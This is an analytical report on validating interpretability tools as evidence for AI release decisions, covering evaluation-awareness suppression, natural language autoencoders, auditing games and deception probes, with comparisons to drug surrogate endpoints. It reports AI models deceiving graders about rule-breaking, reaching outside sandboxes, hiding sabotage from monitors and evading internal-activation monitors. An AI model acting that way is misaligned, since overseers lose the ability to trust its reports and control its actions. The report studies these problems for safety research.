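The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be so difficult to test. One way would be to suppress the model's awareness of being tested while it handles real harmful requests. Suppression should change very little if the model rarely suspects a test in those conversations, but it should make the model noticeably more cooperative if that suspicion is part of its defence against such requests.

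The suppression was also incomplete. Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Opus 4.6 almost stopped saying that it might be in a test, but the oracle's answers still indicated fairly often that Opus recognised the test. More thorough suppression might have had a larger effect.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Suppression again moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, but to a level still below that of the unmodified Opus 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

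The result for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later in April, sounds more worrying. Suppression produced more deceptive behaviour, according to the website kingjinsight's summary of the model's system card. This may be the closest public example of a bad interpretability finding about a model that was about to be released, and it did not stop the release.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a probe's score, because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the result. But that result was still behaviour in a test. Interpretability made the behavioural test harder to game but did not replace it, so the finding is not a surrogate endpoint in the regulators' sense. It is closer to the laboratory evidence that supplemented nirmatrelvir's small heart study. The comparison with drugs is this report's inference, not Anthropic's.

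### Turning activations into text

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for this in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study:

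- The *verbaliser* $V$ receives a single activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it.
- The *reconstructor* $R$ receives only the text and tries to work out what the activation was.

Training reduces the average error of the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal L=E\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big],\qquad z=V(h)$$

The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text lets the reconstructor get closer to $h$, while the reconstructor learns from the texts that the verbaliser produces. Their joint score is the fraction of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers:

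$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{E\big[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\big]}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Without preliminary training, the verbaliser starts by writing nonsense, because the original model never received activations in this form. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the passages that the activations came from. This brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

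The text has to carry information about the activation because it is the reconstructor's only input. But the training does not reward the text for being true, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

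They also tested whether the text describes something that affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the text suggested the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text and made related changes, such as carrots to cheese. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then tended to finish with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked only about half the time.

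The texts were weakest on factual accuracy and often invented details about the passage the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one text named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring words. Researchers can check such claims against the passage, but they cannot directly check claims about what the model has recognised or intends.

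Reconstruction is itself a kind of surrogate, though this is again an inference. The researchers want informative and truthful text, but they train for text that allows good reconstruction. As the reconstruction score rose, the texts became more informative on five tests with known answers, although on one of them accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. A higher score is therefore some evidence that the text is more informative, but not that it is more truthful.

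For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to make a model more or less likely to recognise a test, then checked whether the tool's readings moved the right way:

- **Real use against tests.** The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude for coding, both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.
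- **Direct changes to activations.** In all six evaluations they tried, pushing the activations towards awareness raised the readings, and pushing them away lowered the readings.
- **More realistic prompts.** Readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The tool seems to track the model's awareness of being tested, but only in relative terms. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model recognises a test a fifth of the time. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the tool flagged, so the tool missed some cases.

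### What the tool contributed before release

In the assessment of Mythos Preview, the tool examined the model's replies during automated audits, after Anthropic had removed conversations that openly mentioned testing. It found no sign of awareness of being tested in 83.0% of replies and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The other 7.6% showed awareness, usually without the model saying so. The tool found only seven such cases in about 2,700 replies from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic.

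Anthropic also built a probe for the same property, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the text-based readings. At least one of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to awareness, and nobody can observe awareness directly to determine which. Anthropic put more trust in the cases that both methods flagged.

The tool was probably more useful for finding the causes of odd behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

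Another case bears more directly on whether a model is safe. Researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Mentions of deception appeared in the text only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model influence its output, confirmed that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied mostly on that result.

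A less reassuring example comes from the training of Mythos Preview. The model used a macro despite instructions not to, then added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The texts described this line as a way to mislead the grader, an aim the model never stated openly. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning influenced what the model did.

### What the release decisions rested on

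At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards Opus 4.6 needed. They received a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and a separate internal team's comments on it. Anthropic's listed evidence for this decision includes automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and assessments by outside experts, but not interpretability.

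Anthropic had more difficulty judging whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, because the model's scores had roughly reached the level where the tests could no longer rule it out. The company relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its staff. The survey therefore had a more direct role in the formal decision than any interpretability finding.

Interpretability also appears in a different argument, about whether a model might secretly work against its developer. In its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues, among other things, that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. It supports this claim with "exploratory" interpretability work, tests of the model's reliability, and exercises with model organisms. Anthropic used interpretability in the same way in a broader risk report in early 2026.

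Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This was Anthropic's most restrictive release decision of the year, and it had nothing to do with interpretability. The model was also, by Anthropic's account, the best aligned it had trained.

Incidents have had more influence than internal readings on Anthropic's view of alignment risk:

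- In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had rated the risk from Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low. It found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.
- By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating from very low to low. The reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.
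- Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

Anthropic has since postponed *pre-training*, usually the first stage of development, for its next generation of models. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the start moved from November 2026 to January 2027, and the company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The company wants time to protect its models better against theft and to improve its alignment standards. A developer can evidently postpone a model without proof of a problem, so a weak internal warning could in principle be enough to prompt a delay.

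The newest Claude models show why such warnings may come to matter more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced them on 9 November as one model with two levels of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability.

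In one behavioural test, Anthropic ran the models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of this improvement might not carry over to real use if Mythos 5.2 recognised more of the scenarios as tests. Repeating the scenarios while suppressing the models' awareness of being tested would help to show how much.

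Developers may be using internal evidence even though no release has been stopped because of it. Most of the findings Anthropic published were mild, and unfavourable behavioural findings did not stop releases either. For example, Opus 4.6 had become better at hiding sabotage from a monitor that could read its reasoning, but Anthropic judged that this did not affect its decision to release the model. A developer might also retrain a model after an unfavourable internal finding and never mention it, in which case outsiders would see only the release of the corrected model.

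### Who decides, and by what standard?

Anthropic's policy left the decision on Opus 4.6 to its executives. Outside organisations can test a model and publish what they find, but they have no vote in the decision. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute both examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

A dispute over the same release showed the limits of this role. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, even though a METR report estimated that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure refers to a different internal model, though one of fairly similar ability. He also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying which result would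 have changed its mind, which would mean that even the behavioural evidence has no clear passing threshold.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the EU has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the accompanying Code of Practice, under which evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and must limit the chance that a model deceives its testers. Under the Code, developers must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, and their own evaluators should have access to activations where appropriate.

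The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 for biological and cybersecurity risks. As of May 2026, Apollo Research described developers as giving outside testers access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company has also briefed the White House on cases where Claude took unintended actions, some of them on government websites.

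None of the rules that Apollo Research discusses states what an internal reading must show before a developer may rely on it. The Code of Practice comes closest, but it deals with access to activations and the quality of evaluations in general. By contrast, the E14 guideline for heart safety specifies which study to run and what result counts as negative. An equivalent for evaluation awareness might require a developer to suppress that awareness by a stated method and show that misuse scores rise by no more than a stated amount, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Nobody appears to have adopted such a rule.

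### The case for letting outsiders look inside

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own staff. The minimum access it asks for includes a model's unedited written reasoning, its activations, and versions with weaker safeguards. Apollo also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested if the developer can. It suggests evaluators could work in isolated environments to protect trade secrets and security.

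Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the company's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders could not have run these experiments through an ordinary user's account, because they involved editing the model's reasoning while it worked. But the experiments did not require access to the model's activations, so they support deeper access in general more than they support interpretability.

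To support the use of activations, Apollo cites Mythos Preview, which showed awareness without mentioning it at a rate of 6.5% and mentioned it at a rate of 0.8%. An evaluator who reads only the model's words would miss most of these cases. Apollo also expects activations to be harder to disguise through training than outputs. That is plausible, but the Mythos Preview figures do not test it.

Apollo overstates its evidence when it says that, without such access, evaluators must assume awareness materially affects every test. In Opus 4.6, suppressing awareness made no clear difference to blackmail, flattery or biology questions. This might be because the suppression was incomplete or because awareness had no effect. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it runs evaluations for AI developers. Its case for equal access does not depend on awareness affecting every test, because outsiders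 would need that access to find out which tests awareness distorts.

A separate critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, agrees that Anthropic was thorough and open about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are too confident. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. The essay also argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and warns that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

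Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Natural language autoencoders help with reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but they don't resolve the concern about shared assumptions, because both halves of the tool start as copies of the model under study and other Claude models grade much of the output. Attribution graphs and searches of the training data provide a partly independent check. Outside researchers with access to the activations could provide another by building their own tools and comparing the readings.

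## How could an interpretability measure be validated?

A rule about what an internal reading must show would need a context of use, as a drug marker does. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask for something similar from interpretability research in general. They think the field lacks agreed standards and want researchers to specify who can act on a finding, what action it supports and where it applies.

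The table sketches a context of use for one deception probe. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real probe.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| What the probe reads | Activations at one fixed layer while the model writes a reply, turned into a score from 0 to 1 for each conversation |
| Models covered | Versions of one named base model, all trained by the same general method and never trained against the probe |
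| Test conditions | 10,000 conversations from a fixed set of tasks |
| Decision | If more than 1% of conversations score above 0.9, the developer delays the release and investigates |
| Error rates | The probe misses fewer than 5% of deceptive models and flags fewer than 10% of honest ones |
| Uses not covered | Clearing a model for release, or showing that retraining has removed a flaw |

Researchers can validate this diagnostic use on models whose flaws they already know. The surrogate use, in which a lower score after retraining counts as proof of safety, requires evidence that changes in the score predict changes in behaviour.

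Some basic checks apply to either use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends repeating an interpretability method with several random seeds and reporting which findings hold up every time. It also proposes measuring whether a component $S$ inside the model is responsible for a behaviour $B$:

$$\text{Necessity}(S,B)=1-\frac{\text{performance on }B\text{ without }S}{\text{normal performance on }B}$$

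Researchers remove $S$ by replacing its activations with neutral reference values. If a model lies in 40% of test conversations normally and 10% without $S$, removing $S$ eliminates 75% of the lying, so the necessity of $S$ for lying is 75%. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the behaviour remains when only $S$ is active, and *specificity* measures how much changing $S$ affects other behaviours.

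These checks help rule out the equivalent of nicotine stains, a signal that accompanies deception without causing it. They don't show that a probe is a good surrogate, because a retrained model might deceive in a way that doesn't involve $S$.

### A method from product testing

The most relevant work on the surrogate use comes from the testing of AI products. Companies often try out a change offline, by having an AI model grade sample outputs, and then run a live trial in which randomly chosen users get the new version. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company can skip the live trial. He separates four kinds of validity that an offline test might have:

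| Kind of validity | What it means |
|---|---|
| Output-level | The grades agree with human labels on individual outputs |
| Cross-system | The test ranks whole models in the same order as people do |
| Unit-level | Within one trial, the score accounts for the change's whole effect on each user (Prentice's condition) |
| Trial-level | Across many changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on users |

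Developers usually check the top two, but a decision to release a change without a live trial depends on trial-level validity. Even perfect unit-level validity would not be enough for that decision. Suppose every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through whatever the score measures, but a higher score helps users in half the trials and harms them in the other half. Prentice's condition can hold exactly in every trial, yet the company cannot use the gain in score to predict whether the next change will help.

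Agreement with human labels can also hide a bias that matters. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the AI grader recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, which sounds reliable. A change raises the true share of good answers by 2 percentage points, to 65%. But the grader is 3 points worse at recognising good answers in the new version's style, so the measured effect is

$$0.85\times2-0.03\times65=-0.25$$

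The 0.85 is the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1. The company would see a small decline where there was a real improvement, and grading more answers would only make it more confident in the wrong result.

A probe could have the same problem, though this is an inference. Suppose a model deceives in 20% of conversations, and the probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 22% of all conversations. If retraining changes only how the model represents deception, so that the probe now catches 60% of deceptive conversations, the share flagged falls to 16%. The developer would see a drop of about a quarter even though the model deceives as often as before.

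**Noise.** Measurement error makes a good test look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, an AI agent handles customer support, and the outcome is whether it solves the problem without a human taking over or the customer returning within seven days. The true trial-level R-squared is 0.6, but both effects are noisy:

$$R^2_{\text{observed}}=\frac{4}{4+1}\times\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09}\times0.6=0.8\times0.5\times0.6=0.24$$

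The numerator of each fraction is the variance of the true effects across changes, and the denominator is that variance plus the variance of the measurement error. A company that took the 0.24 at face value might discard a useful test.

Researchers who know the size of the noise can subtract it, but the corrected estimate is too high if the errors in the score and the outcome are correlated, which can happen when both come from the same conversations. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 produced an average estimate of 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. The estimate can even come out as 1 if the records include only changes that had passed an earlier check. AI developers should expect both problems, the second because they mostly release models that have already passed other tests.

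Schultzberg then calculates a surrogate threshold effect, as drug researchers do. With an R-squared of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the risk that a released change does not help, the company can release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. The changes in between, about 80% of the total, need a live trial, so even a fairly good surrogate replaces only a minority of trials.

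He also applied the method to 183 archived experiments from the website Upworthy, which had tested different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, the R-squared was 0.023, which is not very surprising because a clear headline may give people less reason to click. The threshold for releasing a change without a live trial was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so the rule would have sent all 183 changes to a trial. The result shows that the method can screen out a poor marker, but it is little evidence of how often AI graders make good ones.

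Schultzberg's paper covers product outcomes such as clicks and solved support requests, not interpretability or catastrophic harm, so applying it to probes is an inference. A study of that kind might take a set of models with known flaws, retrain them in several dozen ways, and measure how much each method changed the probe's score and the harmful behaviour. A handful of methods would not be enough, since even with 14 trials, the bone density project's R-squared for hip fractures was very uncertain.

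### Too few real outcomes

Such a study would need a harmful behaviour that researchers can observe often. The harms that most worry AI developers, such as a model secretly working against them, are rare or have not happened yet. If 1 in every 100 released models had a serious hidden aim, researchers would need about 5,900 releases to collect 59 examples. They would also have to discover the aim in each case, and they would record a model as safe if it hid its aim well enough.

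Milder misbehaviour is more common. For example, models sometimes cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A probe that predicts this cheating would be useful in itself, but using the probe as evidence about sabotage means treating cheating as a surrogate for sabotage, and nobody has validated that surrogate either.

The main alternative to waiting for natural cases is to create the outcome deliberately. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a flaw into a model, called a *model organism*, and then check whether an auditor who does not know the flaw can find it. The result depends on how closely the artificial flaws resemble real ones.

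### What auditing games have found

In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model to have the objective of gaming its training rewards and to keep that objective hidden. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective. This shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result is very little evidence of how often they would find other objectives.

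AuditBench is a much larger set of 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, and chose 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained four versions of each:

- They taught the behaviour either through documents describing it or through conversations demonstrating it.
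- They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue, and the continuations often revealed what the target had learned in training.

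Five interpretability tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly 4 percentage points, apparently because they distracted the auditor with false leads. For instance, one tool pushed the target's activations towards honesty, and the target then often admitted to misbehaviour it did not have.

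Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to regulation. However, with two of the tools that only varied the prompts, the auditor found it in 15 of 16.

A low score can reflect the auditor's limits rather than a failure of the interpretability tool. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked only generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have done better. Validation should therefore include whoever reads the result in the context of use, because the same tool can have different error rates with different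 auditors.

AuditBench also omits one of the two error rates in the table above. All 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a sound model. The auditor was also told that there was a planted behaviour to find, which a real auditor would not know.

The biggest doubt about tests on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw, is whether the results carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one behaviour may leave unusually readable traces, which would make their models easier to audit than real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether a tool's benefit on implanted behaviours transfers to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly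 on how researchers trained the model organism. A developer's choice of training method could therefore make a tool look good or bad, even unintentionally.

Independent checks have begun. *How to train your model organism* (2026) repeated an earlier study's tests of two interpretability tools, partly because that study reported its results in charts without the full numbers.

### How many flawed models would be enough?

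Suppose a probe misses a share $m$ of flawed models. The chance that it detects all of $n$ independent flawed models is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, researchers need enough models that a probe with a 5% miss rate would be unlikely to get a perfect score:

$$0.95^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.95}\approx58.4$$

The test needs 59 models, and the probe has to detect every one. A probe that misses 5% of models would detect all 59 only 4.85% of the time.

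| Miss rate to rule out | Models needed if the probe detects all | Models needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The sample size for validating an interpretability measure is the number of models tested, not the number of conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines ordinary safety tests, in which a model responds to hostile prompts, and gives an example with 520 prompts. By the same arithmetic, 520 harmless answers would show that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than about 0.6% of similar prompts. But testing a probe on 520 conversations with one deceptive model shows only how well the probe detects that model.

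The same paper draws its own parallel with medicine, where a lack of adverse events in small trials counted as evidence of safety in early drug approvals. Disasters such as thalidomide led to demands for trials large enough to detect harm, with the analysis planned in advance.

AuditBench's 56 models are close to the required 59, but they are not independent, because four models share each behaviour. An auditor that can recognise flattery in one model will probably recognise it in the other three trained to flatter. This table shows how much a perfect score would prove under different assumptions.

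| Test set | Independent cases | Miss rates that a perfect score would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden-objectives model | 1 | 95% or more |
| AuditBench, counting each behaviour once | 14 | 19% or more |
| AuditBench, counting every model | 56 | 5.2% or more |

AuditBench probably falls between the last two rows. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of models by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models provide about as much evidence as 22 independent ones, and a perfect score would rule out miss rates of roughly 13% or more.

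Even 22 may be too high, because all 56 models were built from one base model using one team's training methods. The team released versions built on a second base model, Qwen 3 14B, but these have the same 14 behaviours. It also developed its auditing tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the tools had an advantage on those.

All this assumes a perfect score, but the best average score so far is 58%. A better test set would have at least 59 different flaws, preferably from several teams using different base models and training methods, and the people who build the tools would not know the flaws in advance. It would also include at least 29 models without flaws. Even with no false alarms, researchers would need that many to show that a probe flags fewer than 10% of such models.

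### Are the deceptive examples really deceptive?

Counting detections assumes that researchers know which models are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't know this for the most important kind of deception, *strategic deception*. A system deceives strategically when it systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

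Their main difficulty is that the same output can have several explanations:

- **A reflex.** Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may simply have learned a response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- **Role play.** One honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as though writing fiction. When the team asked the model who was likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
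- **A changed belief.** If a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a different company's model, it says that it is Qwen and is hard to talk out of it. It may have come to believe the prompt, in which case it isn't lying.

A probe trained on such examples might learn to detect role play or a reflex. It could then score very well when tested on similar examples and still miss a model with a real plan to deceive.

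Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this problem and find none sufficient alone. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, which are more common than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. These cases provide fairly clear labels for current models, but a probe trained on them might learn to detect the written words and miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down. With model organisms, researchers would still have to show that training gave the model a belief or an aim and not just a habit.

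This objection is strongest against a probe for deceptive intent. AuditBench tests something simpler, whether the auditor found the behaviour that the team trained in, and the answer is known. A context of use could be similarly limited to detecting models trained to conceal certain behaviours. Researchers could validate a probe for that use with current methods, but they would still not know whether it also detects a model that developed its own reasons to conceal something.

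Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a probe trained on simple lies also works on strategic deception. They accept that it might, but say developers need evidence that a detector is informative before they take costly steps based on it, such as pausing deployment. They are more hopeful about studying models that carry out long tasks, since a model's actions can contradict its statements.

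### What could break a validated measure?

A probe validated on one generation of models may not work on the next, much as a surrogate endpoint validated for one class of drug may not work for another. The new models may represent deception differently, or deceive in ways that older models could not. Smith and colleagues also warn that the tests themselves may produce deception in one model and something quite different in another. A developer would therefore have to make new model organisms from each new base model and test the probe again.

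Pooling results from different generations of models would save effort, but it could make a probe look validated even if it couldn't distinguish a safe new model from a dangerous one. Schultzberg illustrates the problem with two constructed groups of changes. Within each group, the test score has no relationship with the outcome, but one group has higher averages on both, so a line fitted to all the points has an R-squared of 0.81. The same could happen with a probe if newer models had both lower probe scores and better behaviour than older ones.

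Training against the measure is a more direct threat. If a developer rewards a model for low deception scores, the model can become more honest or learn to deceive in ways the probe does not detect. Smith and colleagues cite Cundy and Gleave, who found that training with lie detectors can lead to either result, and Bailey and colleagues, who showed that disguised activations can get past defences that monitor a model's internals. A drug cannot adapt to a bone scan in this way, although a company can choose which drugs to develop because they do well on the scan.

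Selection can cause a milder version of the problem even if nobody trains on the score. Suppose a flawed model fails the probe, and the developer retrains it and tests again until it passes. If no retraining removes the flaw and the probe misses 5% of flawed models each time, independently, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$$

The developer could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by keeping a second probe that it never uses during development. The second probe would help only if it failed in different cases from the first.

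Once developers use a measure to decide what to release, it can become unreliable without their noticing. In Schultzberg's setting, a company that trusts its offline test stops running live trials on the changes that score best, so it no longer learns whether those changes help users. He simulated a case in which large gains in the score stopped benefiting users. The company still released about 19 of every 150 changes per period, and about 31% of those released failed to help or did harm, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to live trials detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

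His remedy is random audits, in which the company runs live trials on a random share of the changes it would otherwise release on the score alone. When the company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within 3.5 periods. Audits need not delay a release, because the company can give the new version to most users and keep a few on the old one for comparison.

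Any equivalent for AI safety is again an inference, and it would have to differ from the drug version because a developer could not release a suspect model just to see what happens. The developer could randomly select some of the models that passed the probe and investigate them much more thoroughly, with long behavioural tests, outside auditors and close monitoring of early use. It could also isolate the models that failed and continue to study them to learn how many of the alarms were false.

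The small number of releases makes it hard to validate a probe by auditing only a sample of them. Suppose a developer makes 20 release decisions a year based on a probe and audits 8 of them. If 31% of the models that passed were flawed, and the audits never missed a flaw, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed model. If 5% were flawed, the chance would be only 34%. With so few decisions, it would make more sense to audit every release and use the probe only to decide which models can go out to a limited group of users while the audit continues.

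### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, doubts that interpretability will ever find deceptive AI reliably. He used to believe a popular argument that developers must look inside a model, because a sufficiently clever one can say whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He now thinks people who make this argument judge behavioural tests more harshly than interpretability.

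He gives several reasons why looking inside a model is also unreliable. Models pack many concepts into overlapping patterns of activation, and the best tools for separating them introduce errors. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent. Researchers who find no deception in a model may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of the model they would need to understand to rule it out.

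Nanda uses "reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He does not expect behavioural tests to reach that standard for vastly superhuman AI either. He thinks his forecast could be wrong, particularly if AI systems do much of the research. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

One reply is that researchers might not have to prove that deception is absent. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. This works in principle, but sceptics answer that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20% to 50% of what happens in the small parts of models they cover. Even if an explanation seemed nearly complete, the part researchers kept could also contain something harmful that they had mislabelled.

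Another reply is that experiments with model organisms make behavioural methods look too good. Developers put far more effort into shaping a commercial model's outputs than researchers put into shaping a model organism's, so those outputs may be a worse guide to the model's aims than AuditBench results suggest. Developers would have done less to make its internals look good. This is a serious objection to reading AuditBench as a verdict against interpretability, but it holds only if developers do not train against their probes.

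Some critics, more pessimistic than Nanda, doubt that an internal finding could persuade other people that a model is deceptive unless the model also behaved badly. Validation is the obvious answer, since a probe with a known record on flawed models would be easier to believe than a new finding about one model. However, Smith and colleagues point out that nobody yet has the labelled examples to establish such a record for strategic deception.

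Nanda's argument matters most if someone wants to clear a model on internal evidence alone, and less if a probe only has to add something to behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of flawed models and a probe misses 30%. Together they miss only 6% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the probe misses every model that the behavioural tests miss.

Researchers can find out which is closer to the truth by testing the probe only on flawed models that have already passed the behavioural tests. If it detected all five of five independent such models, they could be 95% confident that it catches more than half of them. That result would fall far short of what is needed to clear a model for release, but it would justify running the probe and investigating what it flags.

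## Would acceptance take as long for AI as it did for drugs?

AI developers can avoid some of the delays that slowed the acceptance of surrogate endpoints, but not all. A team could test a probe on five flawed models within weeks, while the project to qualify hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint took about 12 years. Slow experiments were only part of the delay in medicine, because researchers and regulators also lost time gathering scattered data, agreeing on standards, reviewing applications and recovering from failures. Few published works compare the delays in the two fields, so most of the judgements about AI here are inferences.

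### Waiting for outcomes

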